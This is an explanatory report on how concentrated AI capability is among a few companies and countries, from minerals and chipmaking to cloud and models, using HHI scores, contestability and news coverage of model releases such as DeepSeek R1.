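# The concentration of AI capability in a few companies and countries, and its geopolitical consequences

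## What does it mean to say that AI capability is concentrated?

AI capability is concentrated to the extent that a small number of companies and countries build, run and control the most capable AI systems. These systems are built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all the companies that train frontier models, known as frontier developers, are American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A less visible group of firms and states supplies the chips, the machines for making chips, and the minerals.

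One argument is that the steady news of model releases distracts people from who will control AI capability in the long run. To judge this argument, readers need to know something about how models are made and what exactly a few companies or countries might control.

### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a finished model is essentially a huge file of weights. An algorithm sets these weights during training. The network works through examples, and whenever its output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

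The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't yet adapted to a particular use. Post-training then prepares the model for use. People or automatic checks score its answers, and further training reinforces the ones that scored well. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. The data, staff and machines needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

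Compute is the industry's term for the computing power that all this uses. Training takes only part of it, because chips also have to run the finished model every time someone asks it a question, a step called inference. Newer "reasoning" systems write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more compute per question than earlier ones did. A developer with an excellent model but too few chips can therefore serve only a few customers.

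The developer of a working model can keep it for its own use, as an internal model. It can also let outsiders send requests over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay on machines it owns or rents. API customers never possess the model and can suddenly lose access to it. A third option is to publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Even when the weights stay private, rivals can gain some of a model's capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about internal models, and any measure that counts only released models will miss them.

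### The AI stack

A model is one link in a chain of inputs called the AI stack. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) treats each link as a separate market, with raw materials "upstream" and the user "downstream".

The AI supply chain starts with minerals. Chips need silicon, which smelters make from quartz, and gallium, which refiners recover in traces when they process aluminium ore. Power lines need copper, grid batteries need graphite and lithium, and some wind turbines need rare-earth magnets. The next input is electricity. The usual obstacle for a new data center is getting a grid connection, which depends more on construction and permits than on any seller's market share.

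Chipmaking is one stage of the AI supply chain and has several steps of its own. Engineers design a circuit with specialised software. A factory then prints it onto silicon with lithography machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other firms produce the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Finally, advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into an accelerator, the kind of chip used to train and run AI models.

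Cloud companies fill data centers with these accelerators, use some themselves and rent out the rest. The few largest, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Some frontier developers train on their own chips and others on rented ones. Applications are furthest downstream. A bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, may be one company's product, running on a second company's model in a third company's data center. But one company may also do nearly everything. Google designs AI chips, owns data centers, trains frontier models and builds them into its search engine. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats this spread across layers as a risk to competition in its own right, because such a firm can favour its own products and make it costly for users to leave.

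The stack matters because a firm or state that controls an input can sometimes withhold it. An input is a chokepoint if one firm or country can withhold it and there is no ready substitute. Its importance has little to do with its price. Akimitsu shows why using the standard result that a one percent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by one percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold jump in its price would make the chip less than one percent more expensive, but without gallium the chip could not be made at all. The danger with such inputs is losing the supply, which a study of prices alone would overlook.

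### Four things a few hands can hold

Saying that AI capability is concentrated can mean that a few developers make the strongest models, that a few owners have most of the compute, or that a few companies serve most of the people and businesses that use AI. It can also mean that a few parties decide who gets access. A developer controls access when it keeps a model internal, a cloud company when it turns a customer away, and a government when it refuses an export licence, even if the government owns no chips.

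AI capability can easily be concentrated in some of these ways and not in others. Imagine a country with ten developers whose models are equally good. All ten rent their chips from the same two cloud companies, half from each. One phone assistant handles 80 percent of all requests and passes each to whichever model is cheapest that day, while twenty small apps share the remaining requests equally. The law requires foreigners to get a permit from one ministry before using any of the models. Model-making in this country is widely spread, but two companies hold the compute, one company has most of the users, and one ministry controls foreign access.

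A neighbouring country might have a single developer, far ahead of everyone else, that publishes its model's weights. Hundreds of firms there own data centers, and all of them host the model for their own customers. Model development is as concentrated as it can be, yet no one can refuse anybody the current model. The developer may still decide to keep the next one to itself. For now, people are harder to shut out in this country than in the first, although looking only at the developers would suggest the opposite.

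Access is the hardest of the four to observe, because it may not show up in sales figures until someone uses it. The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks at the model layer. It is concerned that large incumbents in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity or finance would get these models while their smaller competitors would not.

### Putting a number on it

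For the things that do have market shares, economists and competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. One takes each supplier's share of the market in percent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share, s₂ is the second's, and so on through all n suppliers. A single supplier with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000, which is the maximum. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring makes large shares count for far more than small ones. If one firm has 90 percent of the market, it contributes 8,100 by itself. The other 10 percent adds at most 100, if a single rival holds all of it, and almost nothing if it is split among hundreds of tiny rivals. Akimitsu relies on this to leave small suppliers out of the sum when a source lumps them together, which makes the published figure a lower bound.

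The index is easier to picture as the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 10,000 divided by the index. Akimitsu credits this reading to the economist Morris Adelman. An index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms, and 8,100 corresponds to about 1.2.

The usual benchmark comes from American law. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the Merger Guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, a market that scores above 1,800 on the index is highly concentrated. That threshold falls between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). It dates from 1982, but the agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. If a merger leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that the merger harms competition, and the companies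 may try to prove otherwise. This presumption doesn't apply to a firm that reached a 90 percent market share by building a better machine, so in most discussions of AI, crossing the 1,800 threshold has no legal consequence.

In the first invented country, the ten developers score 1,000, the two cloud companies score 5,000, and the phone assistant and its small competitors together score 6,420. The ministry has no score because its power to refuse can't be measured as a market share.

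The result also depends on whether one adds up shares by company or by country. If six of ten equal-sized developers are in one country and four are in another, the market scores 1,000 by company and 5,200 by country. According to Akimitsu, the real model layer is also dispersed among firms but highly concentrated by country. A competition lawyer and a defence ministry could therefore look at the same data and reasonably disagree about whether there is a problem.

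### What the index cannot settle

Economists have long warned against reading too much into concentration figures. They are mostly interested in market power, the ability to hold prices above competitive levels, and concentration is at best a clue to it. Shapiro (2019), in *Protecting Competition in the American Economy*, argued that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since a market may become more concentrated simply because efficient firms win customers. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019), in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?*, also warned against inferring market power directly from concentration and called for detailed studies of individual industries. Shapiro still recommended stricter merger control and closer scrutiny of dominant firms, including "the tech titans".

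The meaning of a concentration figure also depends on how one defines the market. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, argue that such a figure cannot show market power unless the products it covers are reasonable substitutes for one another. They give the example of regional shop chains that expand across a country. National concentration rises as a few chains come to dominate, but shoppers in each town may have more stores to choose from than before.

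The market for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines is easy to define because chipmakers that need them have no substitute. Akimitsu considers market boundaries settled for every layer of the AI stack, but this is harder to accept for models. Someone who wants help with a routine letter can choose among dozens of models, while someone with a task that only the best two can do has two options. A concentration figure for all model use averages over both cases.

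Shapiro and Yurukoglu expressly leave aside the political power of large firms, which they consider important but say requires different evidence. The same is true of states' power over supply. A sole supplier that charges a fair price may pose no problem for consumers and still be able to stop a foreign country's data centers from expanding, so the economists' caution does not show that a high concentration score upstream is harmless.

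### Concentrated and uncontestable

Firms in a market with few competitors may still be under threat from newcomers. The economist William Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defined a contestable market as one that newcomers can enter on equal terms with existing firms and leave without losing the money they put in. In such a market even a monopolist has to keep its prices down, because if it overcharges, a rival can enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. He meant the idea as a benchmark, and added that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable.

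Frontier AI is not contestable in the strict sense, because a challenger can resell or rent out its chips but cannot recover what it spent on a training run if a better model appears the following month and customers leave. In the looser sense now common in competition policy, a market is contestable if newcomers can realistically displace the leaders, however few leaders there are. The OECD treats this as the critical question for AI, ahead of how concentrated the markets are at any one moment. Contestability in this sense depends on whether users can switch easily, whether anyone controls access to the market, and whether incumbents shut rivals out.

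Concentration and contestability vary independently. A city with fifty taxi owners that issues no new licences has a low HHI but no contestability. The model layer looks more like the opposite case. The OECD describes it as highly oligopolistic, but also finds that developers tend to stay among those offering the best performance for the price for only a few months. This turnover is good evidence that existing developers compete with each other, but weaker evidence that a newcomer without a great deal of money could join them. It doesn't show how contestable the layers underneath are, and the obstacles to entry that the OECD lists there include long development times and know-how that comes only with production.

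Because no single number captures all this, Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard for competition authorities. It would track market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in rank among firms, switching by users, and access to strategic inputs. The weights would differ between technologies and change over time. Access to strategic inputs matters in AI because, however often the lead in models changes, every contender needs advanced chips, and all of those chips currently depend on ASML's machines.

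## What does news about model releases show, and what does it leave out?

A newspaper reader is far more likely to hear about a new AI model than about market shares in cloud computing or lithography. According to one argument, this coverage leads the public and policymakers to neglect who owns AI, how states compete over it and who gets to use it. On this view, journalists write about AI mainly when a company announces something, and an announcement is a poor guide to who holds power because it covers one model and leaves out most of the chips, money and rules behind it.

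In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto complained that reporters rarely return to a product to ask whether it worked or anyone adopted it. Felix Simon, who studies AI and journalism, said in the same article that coverage concentrates on big releases and underestimates the effects AI already has. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, argue that the preoccupation with whether America or China is winning leaves more basic questions unasked.

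### Does coverage follow releases?

The most direct count comes from a 2018 study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen), which covered eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. According to Nielsen's later *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33 percent of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study concluded that the coverage treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter and played down what public action could achieve, which is close to the distraction argument. But it came out four years before ChatGPT, and it counted industry news of all kinds, not just new models.

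Newer studies mostly look at when coverage rises and how positive it is. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles that 500 outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. It found that 57 percent of the coverage was positive, but the optimism rose around model launches, conferences and investment announcements and faded in between. OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies, and Anthropic 4 percent. Among industry leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman received a third of the attention and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip designer Nvidia, 13 percent. These figures come from a company that sells media monitoring, but *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found a similar pattern in 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, which the study links to major AI developments. Most headlines were neutral, while 18.3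 percent were positive and 5.1 percent negative. Two of the five main themes were investment and market growth.

Business also dominated in Denmark. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read and sorted 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They rated 47 percent as positive and 21 percent as negative, and more than half were about company strategy or technology. Their search excluded stories about AI in the United States and China, so the study offers little evidence about how Danish papers cover the large developers' launches.

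Other studies found much less enthusiasm. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading US dailies, found a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses than in speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, along with 4,000 articles on other subjects. They estimated that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But the estimate for North American articles on other subjects was 41 percent, so much of this caution probably reflects how newspapers there write in general.

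*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) tested the effect of releases more directly. The study covered 14,752 articles from 14 US outlets and compared tone in the month before and the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Only the GPT-3 release had a reliable overall effect, making the tone more negative. The search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it may have missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

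These findings weaken the charge of hype more than the claim that companies set the agenda, because even a sceptical article about a new model covers a subject the company chose. Even a cautious newspaper may get most of its information from the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that the people whom the New York Times mentioned and quoted on AI in early 2024 came disproportionately from commercial technology companies. Launches plausibly drive a large part of AI coverage, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 count for the years since ChatGPT.

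### What a release leaves out

In September 2026, ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 new models, by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei's count. UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*, a Taiwanese report on the count, says that the total includes image and voice models but excludes products that improve on another company's model. The Indian broadcaster NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 launches by major American developers in the same month, but included updates and variants. The evaluation site BenchLM, which counts only language models, listed 39 from Chinese companies and 59 from American ones for January to September, although China was ahead in several months.

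Either country could therefore appear to lead, depending on the count. All of these totals count a small, cheap model the same as a company's flagship, and several of the Chinese releases in September were small and cheap. One model, Space Bunny Alpha, was released anonymously. It appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, on the day China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Washington. It performed well and quickly gained users. Observers believe it came from the Chinese start-up MiniMax.

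News of a model release leaves out much of what gives a company power. Test scores do not show how many chips the developer has or how many people built the model. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Releases sometimes give some evidence of how much China depends on Nvidia. For example, the Chinese companies iFlytek and China Telecom used only Chinese-made chips to train and run the models they launched in September. But a successful training run does not show how many of those chips China can make.

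Information about money usually comes from other sources. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* mentions reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had raised funds at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. Investors' names and the rights they obtained are probably more useful for working out who will control these companies in ten years than a benchmark table that will be out of date within months.

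News about releases leaves out models that companies use only internally. So does China's public registry, where companies must file generative AI models before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 of these filings and found that private companies, rather than the state, were driving development. The registry includes many companies that international news never covers, but it rarely records new versions of a model. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry.

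Access is easier to see, at least at launch, because outsiders can look up the price and the list of eligible countries. The developer can change both later unless it publishes the weights.

### What DeepSeek R1 revealed

Despite these gaps, a release is one of the few events that give outsiders something to measure. They can test the model, compare its price with others and, if the weights are public, examine it on their own machines. In January 2025, DeepSeek, then an obscure company in Hangzhou, changed many people's beliefs about AI by releasing R1, a reasoning model that was competitive with American ones. According to Liu and Widder, R1 needed only a small fraction of the compute that its American rivals were assumed to use. The release also upset beliefs about Chinese politics. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls that Xu Chenggang, a China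 scholar at Stanford, had thought censorship would probably keep Chinese language models from approaching ChatGPT's level.

After R1's release, investors worried that developers who could build good models with less compute might buy fewer Nvidia processors. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The release had made people think hard about the AI stack, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But demand did not fall that year as investors had feared. According to Carma, Nvidia went on to book $500 billion in chip orders and became the first company worth $5 trillion. R1 was good evidence of how much compute a strong model needs, but a poor guide to who would profit from AI. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports a similar scare in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean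 chip shares.

The excitement over R1 also gave people too narrow a picture of Chinese AI. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis that listed more than a dozen other Chinese organisations openly publishing high-performing models. Later releases did more to correct this impression, with Chinese companies launching five notable models in eight weeks in the summer of 2026. The Beijing-based analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026), took this as a sign that China now has a repeatable way of producing models close to the frontier.

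In the same article, one complex task costs $0.03 to run with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. For a customer in a poorer country, that difference may matter more than which model is slightly better. The figures don't show whether DeepSeek is that much more efficient, accepts thinner profits or spends its investors' money to win users.

### One model, four readings

Liu and Widder compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They used Reddit for the American public and the question-and-answer site Zhihu for the Chinese public. Much of the talk across these groups was about the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek had used to train R1. Nvidia built the H800 to a reduced specification so that it could sell the chip in China despite US export controls.

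American officials saw the chips as evidence that export controls were leaking. A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, China's state news agency, argued that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users connected the chips with Nvidia's share price.

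From this comparison, Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race help create it. Politicians and companies use these claims to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite those measures as proof that a race is under way, and the cycle repeats. With chips, Washington restricts exports, Nvidia makes a weaker chip for China, a Chinese company does well with it, and officials treat that success as a reason for more restrictions. Similarly, investors and governments pay for data centers because they believe that capability comes from ever more compute, and the data centers then seem to confirm that belief. R1 could have weakened that belief, but American officials responded that efficient Chinese models made faster construction more urgent.

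The most persuasive part of this account is that almost any result could have supported the restrictions. If R1 had been a poor model, officials could have said that the controls were working. The account is less convincing as an explanation of what causes the policies. Texts show how people justified a policy, but not whether governments would have adopted it without the talk of a race. The United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, more than two years before R1, so the reaction to R1 can at most explain why officials kept or tightened them. The rivalry may also be real even if both governments exaggerate it.

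American policymakers already pay attention to rivalry between states. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI as a contest between hostile countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same view in both parties, quoting the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America has to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China". When R1 came out, the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. News of Chinese releases makes American policymakers think about China more, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument claims.

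Chinese leaders may see the contest differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors are almost entirely responsible for the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. But Beijing does pay attention to its relative position. Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as Beijing's view of the country's technology and economy has changed. The 2026 paper warns that China could still feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, which would be Liu and Widder's cycle operating between two countries.

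### Do ownership and distribution get lost?

It is harder to judge whether the news neglects the question of who owns AI and who benefits from it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 articles from six countries, all of which reported some harm from AI. In American outlets, the most common category was socioeconomic and environmental risk, which appeared in 37.3 percent of the articles. This is weak evidence against neglect, because the category combines inequality with cultural and environmental harm, so an article about a data center's water use counts the same as one about who owns the data center. Coverage also varied with outlets' politics, with these risks appearing in 40.2 percent of articles in centre-right American outlets and 25.7 percent in outlets further to the right.

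Some newspapers did write about power. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers reported struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. But Magalhães argued that they presented AI as inevitable, which suited the large technology companies, and gave too little space to people who wanted to resist it.

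No experiment has tested whether launch news makes people care less about ownership, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested a similar claim, that warnings about AI destroying humanity distract from the harm it does today. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but participants were still more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses.

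So worrying about one thing need not make a person worry less about another, but institutions may be different. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A newsroom has a limited number of reporters, and Porto complained that they had moved on to the next product before they could find out whether the last one worked.

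A release can also prompt discussion about who gets access to AI. In September 2026, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, one of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, published a blog post imagining a future in which a few companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that the post went viral and that prominent Chinese media covered it sympathetically. Liu argued that developers should supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be trusted to do so.

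People in Washington tend to return to the question of who is ahead. Qian writes that "many are still living in the DeepSeek shock", even though Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year. On a recent visit there, several people told Qian that the United States needed a larger lead before it could comfortably slow down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

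## How concentrated is AI, from minerals to models?

Models are the least concentrated part of the AI stack by the usual measure, the HHI, which is the sum of squared market shares. Akimitsu scored each layer this way and found that a dozen developers share the use of AI models, while one country produces nearly all the world's gallium. This supports part of the distraction argument, since models get most of the news and launch coverage rarely mentions the inputs with the fewest suppliers. However, measuring market share by money instead of usage roughly doubles or triples the score for models.

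### One scale for every layer

Specialists in minerals, chips and cloud computing each measure concentration in their own units, which makes the layers hard to compare. Akimitsu converted published figures to a single index, as of July 2026, in a public dataset that gives each number's source, date and one of four confidence grades. "Measured" figures come from an official count, such as the US Geological Survey's statistics on gallium, and "derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's figures for cobalt refining. A "proxy", the lowest grade, stands in for something that nobody has counted directly. Cloud computing and model use are both graded as proxies, because the cloud data cover revenue rather than installed computing power and the model-use data cover one company's traffic on one day.

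| Layer | Market | Shares counted by | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Use of models on OpenRouter | Company | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | Cloud infrastructure | Company | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Chipmaking | Chip-design software | Company | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
| Chipmaking | High-bandwidth memory | Company | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chipmaking | Advanced packaging | Company | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
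| Chipmaking | Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Company | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Minerals | Copper mining | Country | 23% (Chile) | 1,206 |
| Minerals | Cobalt refining | Country | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Minerals | Rare-earth processing | Country | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Minerals | Graphite processing | Country | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Minerals | Gallium production | Country | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

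Some of these scores are less precise than they look. The scores for advanced packaging, cobalt, rare earths and graphite are the square of the largest share, which belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in packaging and to China in the minerals. They omit smaller suppliers, but this makes little difference, since even in cobalt those suppliers would add at most 441 points.

A few important steps have no index because Akimitsu found only the largest share for each. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, which alone would add almost 7,400 points to the index, and Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Electricity has no index either, because the obstacle there is the wait for a grid connection, which is about five years for a typical new American power plant.

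### Why the raw inputs are more concentrated

Geology explains only part of this concentration. Akimitsu compared where minerals are found with where companies mine and refine them, and concentration rose at each step for every mineral with enough data to check. For graphite, the index is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the graphite. It has barely 1 percent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the cobalt. Even for copper, the most widely spread of these minerals, the index rises from 745 for reserves to 1,206 for mining and 2,584 for refining.

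Gallium has no reserve figure because it has no deposits of its own. Western plants refine aluminium ore into about a third of the world's alumina, but they recover almost none of the gallium in the ore. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Each closure made sense for the company, but together they left China as the world's one main supplier. Anyone who wants to restart production has to secure raw material and buyers before building a plant, then learn a process that Chinese refiners have practised for two decades. Those refiners can also cut their prices until the newcomer gives up.

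Chipmaking has similar barriers. Entry is easier downstream, where the OECD says open-source development has lowered the cost of getting started and made developers less dependent on a few providers.

The pattern has exceptions. Copper mining, at the bottom of the stack, scores about the same as model use, and lithography, in the middle, has the highest score. A bigger problem is that Akimitsu counts companies at the top of the stack and countries at the bottom, and the same market usually scores higher when counted by country. A fair comparison also needs a count of models by country.

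### Many developers, two countries

Akimitsu counted frontier models by developer and by country, using a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. By developer, the concentration index was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to roughly twenty developers of equal size. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, almost the same as the score for cobalt mining, 73 percent of which takes place in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

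The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce it, and moving a single model from the first country to the second would lower it to about 5,200. The figures for 2025 are firmer. Of the 164 models in the database that year, 79 were Chinese and 68 American:

(79/164 × 100)² + (68/164 × 100)² ≈ 2,320 + 1,719 ≈ 4,040

The other 17 models can add at most 107 points, even if they all came from one country. So the country index for 2025 was at least 4,040, more than twice the threshold American agencies use for "highly concentrated" and more than eight times the developer index.

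Both scores give every model equal weight, so a developer that releases five modest models counts for five times as much as one that releases a single outstanding model. The database lists more than three frontier models a week for 2025, and few of them can have been among the world's best when they were released. The country result probably still holds, because the OECD also finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. The figure of 490 is much weaker evidence, and readers can infer little from it about how many developers can build a model that rivals the best.

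### What customers use and what they pay for

Usage should be a better guide, since customers ignore weak models, but Akimitsu's usage figure comes from the routing service OpenRouter. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records and estimates that the service handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenRouter handles about 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone processes 3.2 quadrillion. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually technical, and its data doesn't include questions people type into ChatGPT's own app.

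The records include what customers paid, and concentration is much higher when measured in dollars than in tokens. In the week of April 13, 2026, the index by developer was 1,117 for tokens, equivalent to nine developers with equal shares, and 3,436 for dollars, equivalent to about three. Since January 2024, the token index had fallen by 26 percent and the dollar index had risen by 72 percent.

Open-weight models processed 48 percent of the tokens that week but received only 15 percent of the money. Their lower prices account for much of this gap. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that customers send large volumes of low-value work to open models and keep paying for closed ones for high-stakes work. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Researchers disagree about how much price affects use. In *The Emerging Market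 for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated that when prices fall, use rises by a slightly larger percentage, but Borri and colleagues found no reliable effect after stricter comparisons.

The gap between use and spending is even larger on a second service, Vercel's AI Gateway. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic received 65.1 percent of the money spent there in July 2026, for 30 percent of the tokens. That spending share alone would add more than 4,200 points to the index. But Vercel also serves developers, so its customers may be unusually keen on Anthropic's coding models.

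Estimates for the whole industry show less concentration. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* put Anthropic's share of global revenue from language models at 31.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's at 29 percent and Google's at 12.1 percent. Including the smaller companies, the concentration index is about 2,075. Anthropic earned the largest share with only 65 million monthly users, fewer than 2 percent of the total. Meta had the most users, with 1.2 billion in April, followed by OpenAI and Google with about a billion each, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot April 2026* (2026).

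The scores below apply the index to each of these measures, by company and by country. Those calculated from published shares are minimums, because they leave out companies that the sources group as "others".

| What is counted | Period | HHI by company | HHI by country | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released | 2025 | 490 | 4,040 | Akimitsu |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,150 | 5,450 | Akimitsu |
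| Monthly users | April 2026 | 1,630 | 4,930 | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue | First quarter of 2026 | 2,075 | 7,110 | Counterpoint Research |
| Spending on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 3,436 | not available | Borri and colleagues |

By company, the model layer is above the 1,800 line on some measures and below it on others. By country, it is highly concentrated on every available measure, but the leading country depends on the measure. Chinese developers had about 66 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in July, while American companies had about 84 percent of the revenue in Counterpoint's figures.

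Whether concentration is rising or falling is less clear. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the concentration index for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, while concentration in OpenRouter spending rose. The starting point may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI had few serious rivals just after it launched ChatGPT.

More recent revenue figures suggest that two companies are pulling ahead of the rest. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that by the end of July Anthropic was earning revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion and OpenAI at more than $40 billion. An outside estimate for all generative AI was $175 billion in June and has since approached $200 billion, so the two companies probably take between half and three fifths of the total. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead over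 OpenAI, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. OpenAI has since reached nearly $50 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

### How long a lead lasts

A market with two large leaders may still be contestable if the leaders keep changing. The OECD's best evidence on this is its AI Economic Frontier, the set of models that no cheaper model matches in performance. The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and they typically stayed on it for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers making language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 to 47, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price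 index fell by nearly 80 percent.

But a cheap and fairly good model can also be on the frontier, so having eight developers there doesn't necessarily mean that all eight can match the best model.

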